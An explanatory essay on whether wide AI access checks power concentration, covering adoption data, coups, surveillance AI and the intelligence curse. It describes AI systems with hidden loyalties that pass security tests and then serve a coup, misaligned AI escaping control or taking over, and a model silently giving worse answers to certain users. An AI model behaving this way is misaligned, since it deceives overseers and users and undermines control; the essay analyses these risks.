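| Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Employees using AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% | August 2026 | Gallup |
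| Employees using AI at work daily | 16% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Employees who strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done, at organisations that have implemented it | 14% | May 2026 | Gallup |

The share of businesses using AI has kept rising. TechInformed reports that it was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put it at a quarter in December. These figures are hard to compare with those from before November 2025, because the Census Bureau broadened its question that month from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

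Workers in the US are using AI at a much higher rate than firms are adopting it. At the end of 2025, 18% of firms had adopted AI, while 41% of individuals used generative AI for work that November (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Part of the gap arises because most firms are small, and small firms are less likely to use AI. Some employees may also be using a chatbot that their employer has not formally adopted.

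The last row of the table comes closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by adaptation. About half of employees work at an organisation that has implemented AI, so 14% of those employees is only around 7% of the workforce. In the same survey, 65% of employees at these organisations thought AI had improved their productivity. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. So far, AI has mostly helped people do parts of their existing jobs faster.

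Daily use of AI also varies widely by industry. It is 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven other industries. Only 26% of all employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for integrating AI.

### A software patch, a vaccine and an air filter

How soon AI-enabled goods reach people depends on the good, because AI speeds up design much more than it speeds up production or installation.

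A software patch costs almost nothing to copy. Once a developer has written and tested it, devices that update automatically can have it within days. Other devices are slower to patch, such as a hospital scanner that staff can't easily take offline or an old router whose manufacturer no longer supports it. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, attackers used the flaw to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England that were running unpatched or outdated computers. Even if AI had found the flaw and written the patch sooner, hospitals that didn't install it would still have been vulnerable.

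Testing and producing a vaccine takes much longer than designing it. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. In between, the company had to run trials and build up production. Distribution took longer still, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. AI could help researchers choose better candidates and run trials more efficiently, but they would still have to wait to see whether volunteers fall ill.

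Money and labour limit the spread of air filtration, which needs no new invention because high-efficiency filters date from the 1940s. Portable filters only need to be bought and plugged in, so the main constraint in an emergency is factory capacity. Upgrading central ventilation is slower because the work is done one building at a time, and an engineer has to check whether the fans can push enough air through a denser filter. Landlords often pay for upgrades that benefit their tenants, so they have little reason to hurry. Better AI would do little about any of this until it made manufacturing or installation much cheaper.

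The fast spread of one good is not evidence that another will spread fast. A country might patch most of its phones in a week and still need many years to fit filters in its schools. Speed also depends on who makes the decision. A government can order surveillance systems for its own agencies without persuading millions of households to buy anything.

### Attackers need less reform than defenders

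A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, without going through procurement, consulting a union or satisfying a regulator. Most defenders are organisations that have to change how they work, so the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply mainly to them.

Unreliable AI also causes more trouble for defenders than for attackers. If a model writes convincing phishing emails only one time in ten, a fraudster can discard the other nine, but a hospital can't let a model manage its network if it shuts down the wrong machine one time in ten. Attackers can therefore use a capability before it is reliable enough for many defenders.

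Open-weight models lag closed models in cyberattack skills by four to seven months. That is a long time for a company that maintains a web browser and can update it automatically, but almost no time for a water utility that budgets once a year and replaces its control systems once every few decades.

The attacker's advantage has important exceptions. Some defenders can protect many people without asking them to do anything, as when an email provider improves its spam filter for all its users. Some attackers need much more than an AI model. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Bureaucracy can also slow a state's hacking agency, just as it slows other parts of government. The attacker's advantage is therefore greatest where an attack needs only software and the defence depends on thousands of separate organisations.

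### Does power go to the inventor or the adopter?

Slow adoption also affects which countries become powerful. Ding argues that economic strength is the easiest form of power to convert into others, including military strength, and that productivity growth sustains it in the long run. That growth comes from general-purpose technologies, which can improve work in almost every industry but often take four or five decades to do so. On this view, the country that adopts such a technology most widely gains more than the one that invents it or dominates the most exciting new industry.

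One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. He points out that the United States overtook Britain in productivity, rather than Germany, whose challenge to Britain political scientists often explain by its lead in advanced chemicals. He credits the spread of interchangeable manufacturing, which American firms used to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. The United States had many more places that trained practical mechanical engineers, partly because of its land-grant universities. It also had closer ties between researchers, entrepreneurs and engineers. It had these advantages even though other countries had more inventive genius or better research centres.

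If AI works the same way, a country that merely owned the best model would not dominate for long. It would also need many ordinary firms able to use AI, so Ding recommends training more average AI engineers and giving small businesses access to computing power. But his theory is about rivalry between states. A country could adopt AI throughout its economy and lead the world while a few companies or officials controlled the systems everyone in it depended on.

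Ding's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that adoption could be quicker this time because the economy is already nationally integrated and investors understand how much money there is to make. Faster adoption would shorten Ding's timetable but not change his conclusion.

AI that accelerates its own development would be a bigger problem for the theory. A company whose AI did most of its AI research might be able to make every later discovery sooner than everyone else, which Germany's lead in chemicals did not let its chemists do. Only that company would have to adopt AI thoroughly to gain this advantage. If AI went from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within a year or two, the company could pull far ahead while most of the economy was still learning to use an earlier model. Ding's examples offer little guidance here, because they cover decades in which rivals had time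 to copy one another.

Even then, the leader would need chips, electricity, factories and perhaps weapons, most of which come from the wider economy. How well Ding's argument holds up depends on how much power someone could gain through software alone before needing them. Hacking, financial trading and persuasion could each bring a lot of power without new factories, but replacing a country's army or workforce would require them, unless the leader could take over what others had already built.

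## The argument that wide access keeps power in check

A company or government with the best AI could do much less with it if others had AI nearly as good. This is the main reason to expect wide access to protect against extreme power concentration, and it resembles an older argument about weapons. In October 1945, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make.

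Orwell argued that despotism is likely when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, though he expected exceptions. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Muskets could be made almost anywhere, which he thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complicated, but scores of countries could produce them and they were easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Later weapons were harder to make. By Orwell's count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three in 1945.

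Orwell inferred from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb. He expected two or three huge states to agree tacitly not to use it on one another, and to threaten only people who couldn't retaliate. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he wrote, it might have ended the centralised police state, or it might have plunged the world back into barbarism. He therefore thought cheap weapons made lasting tyranny less likely, but he didn't think they were safe.

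AI has features of both of Orwell's categories. Training a frontier model takes an industrial effort, like building a battleship, but copying the finished model costs almost nothing. A person can fire only one musket at a time, so when both sides have muskets, the side with more willing people has more firepower. But one person can direct as many copies of a model as their chips can run, so a government and its citizens could have identical weights and still be very unequal in power. Orwell also said that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and a government that runs the same model on far more chips may well have an answer.

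### The argument step by step

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers have always depended on the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse it.
2. AI labour could replace much of that cooperation.
3. The danger is greatest when only a few people have the best AI.
4. Other people with comparable AI could detect an attempt to seize power, resist it, and bargain with whoever was behind it.
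5. Wide access to AI therefore makes extreme power concentration less likely.

History supports the first premise fairly well. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone who needs that much help has to convince people that the plan is good, or at least acceptable. But a leader may need less cooperation than these examples suggest. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, and many dictators have ruled for decades with the support of a loyal minority. The need for cooperation restrains rulers mainly when the people they rely on can refuse together.

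The second premise depends on how developers train AI as well as on how capable it becomes, because replacing people with AI removes a check on power only if the AI is more obedient than the people were. Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems could replace the generals and officials who might otherwise turn on a ruler. However, an AI system trained to follow the law might refuse an order that a frightened conscript would obey.

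### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

A head of state or military leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and would then not need human support for a coup. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army deploys them. In a third route, called exclusive access, senior people in an AI project or the government could keep for themselves AI that surpasses humans at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build power until they can stage a coup.

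Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties more dangerous. Suppose the head of an AI company has an unreleased model that is far better than anything outside the company. The head could use it to hide a loyalty in another model, which the company then sells to the army. The army's auditors would have only weaker AI to help them look for it, and might find nothing. The head could also use the unreleased model to work out which officials to win over and how to hack other suppliers' military systems. If the auditors and the other suppliers had an equally good model, the auditors would be more likely to find the hidden loyalty, and the suppliers would be more likely to secure their systems.

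Wide access does much less to stop a president who openly orders the army to buy AI that obeys only the president. This president needs no secrecy or technological lead, only systems good enough to do soldiers' work and a command structure that ends with one person. Other people with equally good models still wouldn't control the army's robots. A more direct remedy is a rule about whose orders military AI follows and which orders it must refuse. The third premise therefore holds for coups that rely on having better AI than everyone else, but not for coups by people who already control an army.

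Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make it harder for a hidden loyalty in one company's AI to affect every system. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. Under either proposal, the recipients' independence matters more than their number, because a thousand officials in one ministry may all answer to the same minister.

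Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss stronger measures in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). One would require the leading developer to offer cheap API access to models close to its best. Another would require it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, a tenfold gap is about a third of that jump.

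A limit in these terms has an advantage over a fixed delay because it would force the leader to release models sooner whenever progress sped up. Hadshar and Davidson think such measures, together with outside oversight, could make the leader very unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, but they accept that it would remain hugely powerful. Its rivals would still need enough chips to run the models they bought, and a government would have to be strong enough to enforce the sale. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also wants to spread control deliberately and calls this "forced diffusion", according to ForkLog.

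### What an activist can do with an open-weight model

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues for spreading AI to individuals in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy. He imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company that runs it can read her questions, and a government might obtain them through a legal request or a spy. Running an open-weight model on her own laptop keeps her questions there. She also doesn't need a credit card, which most commercial services require and billions of people lack.

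The Human Rights Foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists in the past year. Gladstein reports that they have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. The foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) estimates that work that once cost $10,000 or $100,000 now costs $10 or $100. These reports come from the people who run the programme, and they describe what activists made, not whether any government gave way. They are good evidence that AI makes small groups more productive, but weak evidence that it changes the outcome of their conflicts with governments.

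The foundation also argues that activists might gain more from AI than governments would. A dictator already has investigators, designers and public relations firms, while most dissident groups have none, so an AI assistant that can do all these jobs helps the dissidents much more. This is plausible for tasks that need only one competent worker, such as building a website or drafting a report. It's less plausible for watching a whole population, because AI could read every message, which a government could never hire enough people to do.

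The activist's computer limits which models she can run. In *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel gives the example of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that runs at a useful speed on a new MacBook Pro. It scores about as well on Artificial Analysis's general index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the best commercial models in late 2025. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Krikorian, 2026, *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*), 80 times as many as the Qwen model. Gladstein concedes that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need.

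A model roughly a year behind the frontier may be enough for drafting, translation and planning. The foundation argues that newer frontier models don't make personal agents much better. But a security service can run thousands of copies of the largest open models. If the activist uses her model to hide a pattern in her group's messages and the service uses a better one to look for it, hers could fail even if it is excellent by last year's standards.

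She could get around the shortage of chips by using a private cloud service. Since May 2026, the foundation has offered activists models that run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server whose contents the cloud company can't read. Activists get a bigger model and their questions stay private, but they have to be able to reach the service. *HRF's AI and Individual Rights Newsletter 2* reports that China's internet regulator had Maple AI, an app of this kind, removed from Apple's Chinese app store. The Human Rights Foundation also reports on proposed Russian laws that would require AI models to run on state-controlled infrastructure. A model already on a laptop would keep working after such a ban, though owning it might become a crime.

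An AI model doesn't give an activist the data that a state has. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13*, from the Human Rights Foundation, describes an unsecured Chinese police database that revealed how facial recognition and personal data can be combined to monitor foreigners. A local model keeps the activist's questions private, but it doesn't hide her face in the street or the location of her phone. Once she invites people to a protest, the police may learn about it from someone's seized phone or from an informer, and her software can't stop them from arresting her.

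An activist's model helps her organise other people, which can be enough while the state depends on them, even though it doesn't offset the state's computing power, police or data. In Gladstein's example, the government has to respond because a crowd turns up, and crowds worry governments partly because soldiers may refuse to fire on them and workers may join them. If AI replaced the soldiers and workers, a well-organised crowd would have much less leverage. Open-weight models on people's laptops are therefore more useful for preventing a government from reaching that point than for removing one that already has.

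### One Western project or several

Competing AI companies have far greater resources than an activist and could use them to check one another. Some people nevertheless want the West to have only one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. They would merge the existing projects or close all but the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project with several, and mostly treat "Western" as meaning American.

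A single project would have no American competitors to race against, although teams within it might still race. Separate companies have a reason to release systems before they are safe, because a rival might release first. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could limit this. Competition can also improve safety, for example when companies scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

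The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling America's computing power could give it a longer lead, and a longer lead makes it easier to pause between building human-level AI and building something far more capable. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the project. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause even with a comfortable lead.

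A single project's model weights would be harder to steal, because it would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government expertise. But the weights would also be more valuable, which might attract more serious attacks sooner. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a merger would do more to stop ordinary thieves than China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying. They also think the government could secure several projects if it chose to.

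They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company has now, and no competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, because nobody else would be selling anything similar. It would probably also work more closely with the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. A merger would therefore weaken both the checks between companies and the checks between companies and the government.

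Careful design could restore some of this. The project might train the models and let many private companies adapt them and sell access, and the law might forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But the project would have no competitors to lose customers to, so its sharing would depend on a policy that someone could reverse. Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a convincing account of what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

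They conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

One way they could be wrong is that the risk of AI itself taking over might outweigh the risk of a few people doing so. Suppose a merger would lower the probability of an AI takeover by *t* and raise the probability of lasting human tyranny by *c*. If *L* is how bad each outcome would be, then on these two grounds alone the merger is worthwhile only if

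*t* × *L*(takeover) > *c* × *L*(tyranny)

If *t* were two percentage points and *c* were six, an AI takeover would have to be more than three times as bad as lasting tyranny to justify the merger. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, below 10%, so *t* must be below ten points. They expect it to be small because a merger would probably intensify the race with China. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, and thinks competition between American companies causes much of it, could accept everything they say about power and still prefer the merger.

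More projects could also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the chance that at least one of five did so would be about 23%. But the chances aren't independent, since developers use similar methods and copy one another. More projects would also mean more attempts at finding a safe method, which the others could then adopt, and the well-behaved systems might help contain a bad one. These benefits are greatest if the defenders can still act after another project has made a mistake. Overall, the case for having two or three projects instead of one is much stronger than the case for having thirty instead of three.

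The two risks also overlap. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems were misaligned, they could take power for themselves. 80,000 Hours adds that competing to become the single dominant actor could encourage everyone involved to take more risks. So someone who worries mainly about AI takeover also has a reason to worry about concentrated human power, though that reason may not be strong enough to justify opposing a merger.

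### Who needs to have access

"Wide access" can mean that a few rival developers have the best AI, that many institutions can use it, or that everyone can download the weights. These differ in whether they end exclusive access and in what they let other people do about an attempt to seize power. None of them affects how much rulers have depended on other people or how well AI could replace those people.

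| | A few rival developers | Many institutions with access | Everyone with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends exclusive access to the best AI | Yes, while the rivals stay close to each other | Yes, if they get the best models | No, because the best downloadable models are months behind |
| Helps others detect a power grab | Partly, since rivals have the skill but can't see inside each other's systems | Yes, if they also have the right to inspect systems | Only a little when the system involved is private |
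| Helps others resist | Yes, with comparable AI and many chips | Yes, if officials still enforce their decisions | Yes, while rulers still need people |
| Helps others bargain | Yes, but mainly for the developers themselves | Yes, until someone withdraws their access | Somewhat, since users can leave a supplier that demands too much |

Rival developers come closest to having comparable AI. They have the chips to run it, and a government that distrusts one of them can buy from another. But they could collude, or a single government could control them all. In either case, the public would have no more protection than under a monopoly. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* describes a possible two-tier arrangement in which AI spreads throughout society while a few companies own the most powerful systems. Competition might then prevent any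 one of those companies from dominating the others, while still giving no one else a say.

Legislatures, courts, auditors, newspapers and universities have less computing power than AI developers, but they have authority or public trust that developers lack. With good AI, a legislative committee could read every contract a ministry signs, and an auditor could test a military system for hidden loyalties before the army deploys it. But their independence would depend on secure access to that AI. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that let its model silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, then reversed it after criticism. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. The problem would be worse for an auditor who used an AI company's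 own model to investigate that company, because the company could silently weaken the model's answers.

Konwinski proposes a research commons, shared by many institutions, with frontier-scale computing power, the latest models, and public and philanthropic funding. He concedes that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook. This wouldn't guarantee a balance of power, since the biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first. But a watchdog with its own computers only needs to be capable enough to check a company's claims, and no single company should be able to shut it down.

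Checking those claims also requires more than the weights. James Landay, in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, argues that outsiders can't really test, reproduce or challenge a developer's work without its training data. Someone looking for a secret loyalty would want to know whether anyone had planted examples of it in that data. Public weights are even less help if a coup relies on a different model that nobody outside the company has seen. A few inspectors with full access to the most powerful systems would be more useful for detection than a huge number of people with an older model.

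Unlike the other arrangements, downloadable weights give users copies that nobody can take back. New releases are less certain, because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and the Chinese government could restrict them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Other countries already rely on these models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Japan's largest model at the time of its March launch was built on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore's flagship model is built on an Alibaba model.

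If China stopped releasing open-weight models, everyone would keep the models they had, but those would fall further behind each month. An activist might manage with an old model for years. A country that relied on open weights to keep up with the leading AI companies would be in trouble much sooner, especially if the releases stopped just as progress was accelerating.

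## How wide adoption can concentrate power

AI can reach almost every country, employer and household and still leave power in fewer hands. It can give governments better means of control, make rulers less dependent on ordinary people, or make everyone depend on the same few suppliers. The case for wide access assumes that AI helps people who resist a ruler about as much as it helps the ruler, which isn't true of some products.

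### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether local governments in China buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million Chinese government contracts for the names of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one contract from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

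They first compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But something else, such as rapid economic growth, might cause both protests and purchases. The researchers therefore used daily weather, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China, to predict when a prefecture would have protests. Weather affects whether people turn out and has no obvious connection with police budgets. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more cameras after unrest. Police departments that had bought the AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks.

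To find out whether the technology works, the researchers asked whether the same weather produced less unrest in places that already had more of it. In simplified form, they estimated

*unrest* = *a* × *weather* + *b* × (*weather* × *AI*) + other factors

Here *weather* measures how favourable conditions are to protest, and *AI* measures the security agencies' accumulated AI purchases up to the previous quarter, both in standard deviations from the average. The estimates are 0.92 for *a* and −0.23 for *b*. So a rise of one standard deviation in favourable weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where the stock of AI was average, but by only 0.69 where the stock was one standard deviation higher. Cameras and AI together cut the effect of the weather by more than half, while cameras without AI made no visible difference.

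Although the weather was random, governments chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may also have recruited more informers or quietly settled more grievances. Beraja and colleagues found no similar effect from AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, so the result is less likely to arise simply because technologically advanced local governments have less unrest. The result also held after they accounted for past unrest and police hiring. But the estimate of *b* is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four main versions of their analysis it is significant only at the 10% level. The data cover only unrest that the media reported, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors usually tolerate news of local protests. The researchers don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

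Chinese repression also helped the industry grow. Companies produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, in the two years after winning their first security contract in an area with recent unrest. Some of this software was for commercial customers. The companies became three times as likely to start exporting.

### Which governments import surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found 1,636 of these export deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

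The average mature democracy made 18 of these deals, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made between eight and nine. But mature democracies also import more of other advanced technologies, such as robots. Relative to those imports, autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI, especially from China. American exports showed no such pattern.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Unrest did not make them more likely to import other advanced technologies, or make mature democracies more likely to import surveillance AI. The purchases coincided with a wider decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. Electoral institutions did not decline in mature democracies that imported the same technology.

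This is reasonable evidence that unrest leads some governments to buy surveillance AI, but much weaker evidence that the purchases damage institutions. Unrest may also lead a government to arrest opponents and censor newspapers in the same year it buys cameras. The data come largely from press coverage and company announcements, which miss secret deals. American companies may be reluctant to announce sales to autocrats, although the results hold when the United States is excluded. The analysis mostly measures whether two countries trade at all, so a security system for one bridge can count as much as one for a capital city.

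Surveillance AI can therefore spread to more countries while power becomes more concentrated inside some of them. Counting the countries that have it would show only the spread.

### If rulers no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers

Ordinary people could also lose power because employers and governments adopt AI to save money, even if nobody uses it for surveillance or plans a coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They think states and large companies look after people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting.

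A state that relies on income tax gains when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and honest courts. Suppose companies replace most of their employees with AI. Wages and income tax fall, and the treasury comes to depend on AI companies and the firms that use their systems. The state can then raise more revenue by building power stations for data centres, but not by improving schools. People without jobs can't strike, and if AI also does the work of soldiers and police, the government has less to fear from a revolt. Competition between AI suppliers wouldn't prevent this, because they would be competing to replace the same workers.

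Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if other governments came to rely on company taxes as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil.

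But countries with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, by contrast, shares its oil wealth because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Political scientists dispute how much oil itself harms democracy, since other lasting differences between countries may explain part of the pattern.

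These cases suggest that people can keep some power after they stop being a government's main source of money, as long as they can still vote it out or threaten to revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to remove the threat of revolt, leaving democracy as the main protection.

Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a broader version of the argument, in the same year. As *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* summarises it, people lose influence over the economy, then over culture and the state, even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. AI produces most of what people read and watch, and officials rely on it to write and interpret laws. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, since people without incomes have less say over which films get made or which laws pass. In the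 past, a culture that left its people unable to work would have lost out to others, but this no longer holds once a society can prosper without human labour.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. This matters because the argument holds only if AI replaces nearly everyone. If AI stopped improving when it could do only half of all jobs, rulers would still need people to do the other half.

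### What automation does to tax revenue

Less complete automation might have much milder effects. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the 27 countries of the European Union, most of which tax labour more heavily than capital. If *s* is the share of national income that goes to workers, then revenue from taxes on labour and capital, as a share of national income, is

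(labour tax rate × *s*) + (capital tax rate × (1 − *s*))

With hypothetical rates of 40% and 20%, a fall in *s* from 60% to 55% would reduce this revenue from 32% of national income to 31%.

In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger. If public services grow as fast as people want, government deficits rise by nearly 1% of the economy, because tax revenue grows more slowly than output. If governments hold services at their old level, deficits fall by 1.5%. Wages rise in both cases. So moderate automation would strain budgets but leave governments with a strong financial interest in healthy, educated workers. The intelligence curse would require far more automation.

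Countries that import their AI may struggle to tax the profits from it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a Britain in which foreign AI suppliers take their profits out of the country as licence fees. Ordinary corporate tax collects little from these profits because British companies can deduct the fees from their taxable income. A tax on robots doesn't capture them either, though a levy on AI revenue would. A country without AI companies could therefore lose income tax revenue and collect little of the AI company tax that Drago and Laine expect governments to rely on. Stronger competition among AI suppliers would shrink their profits, which would help customers but leave less to tax.

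### Votes, ownership and better tools

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that even if people lose bargaining power, they will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could vote to share the gains with workers who lose their jobs, or with everyone through a basic income. Norway is an encouraging precedent. But removing a defeated leader from office has always depended on officials and soldiers who would refuse to help the leader stay. Voters are therefore in the best position if they secure their share before AI replaces those officials and soldiers. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

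Another reply, from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that even if AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned wages, people could tax those wages. This is a good answer to the claim that all of humanity will lose control, provided AI systems do what their owners want. But the paper accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated among people. It considers the disempowerment of everyone by well-behaved AI about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

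The protection people get from ownership depends on how much they own. The poorer half of American households hold roughly 2.5% of the country's household wealth. If all income came from capital and nothing else changed, they would receive about that share of national income before taxes and benefits.

Existing owners might lose out as well. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. People with savings can avoid that mistake more easily today by buying shares in many of the companies that build AI, chips and data centres, but this doesn't help people without savings.

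AI could also make people more productive instead of replacing them. Drago and Laine include this in a plan to "avert, diffuse, and democratize". They would begin with defenses against attack, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases and rewriting insecure software, because they expect that after a catastrophe, frightened voters would let a government take control of AI and might never get that control back.

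Drago and Laine would then spread tools that people direct themselves. A small business could use its own knowledge and data to adapt a model. Individuals could have AI agents that follow their judgement closely and earn money for them. The state would tax the person rather than the agent, so it would again gain when its citizens prospered. Drago and Laine would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards.

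Proposals to strengthen democracy include AI that tracks lobbying, AI auditors that can check secret records without revealing them, faster courts and legislatures, and limits on money in politics. If most people could no longer earn a living, a public fund could own shares in automated companies and pay out part of the profits.

The tools may not protect people for long. Drago and Laine concede that people working with AI will eventually stop outperforming AI alone, but in 2025 they expected this to take at least a few years. One of their examples was Cursor, a coding assistant that left the programmer in charge. Programmers have since handed much longer tasks to agents that need little supervision. A personal agent would earn money for its user only while the user's judgement or data improved its work. Otherwise a company could run the same agent without the user and keep the income. In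 the long run the plan depends on ownership and democracy. The tools are still worth having if they give voters more time to act while employers still need their work.

### Depending on a few suppliers

An organisation that adopts AI also takes on a supplier, and it has few to choose from. A few companies dominate the market for general-purpose models, and TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that run them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly two-thirds of the general cloud market. Together with Meta and Oracle, they hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A customer who switches from one model company to another may still depend on the same cloud company, and almost certainly on TSMC.

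The more an organisation builds around a product, the more the supplier can charge. Suppose an AI service is worth $10 million a year to a hospital after fees, and the next-best service would be worth $9 million after fees. Switching would cost $3 million in new software and training. Over three years, the supplier could raise its fees by a total of almost $6 million before leaving saved the hospital money. If the hospital then dismissed the staff who knew how to run its records and scheduling without AI, leaving would cost even more.

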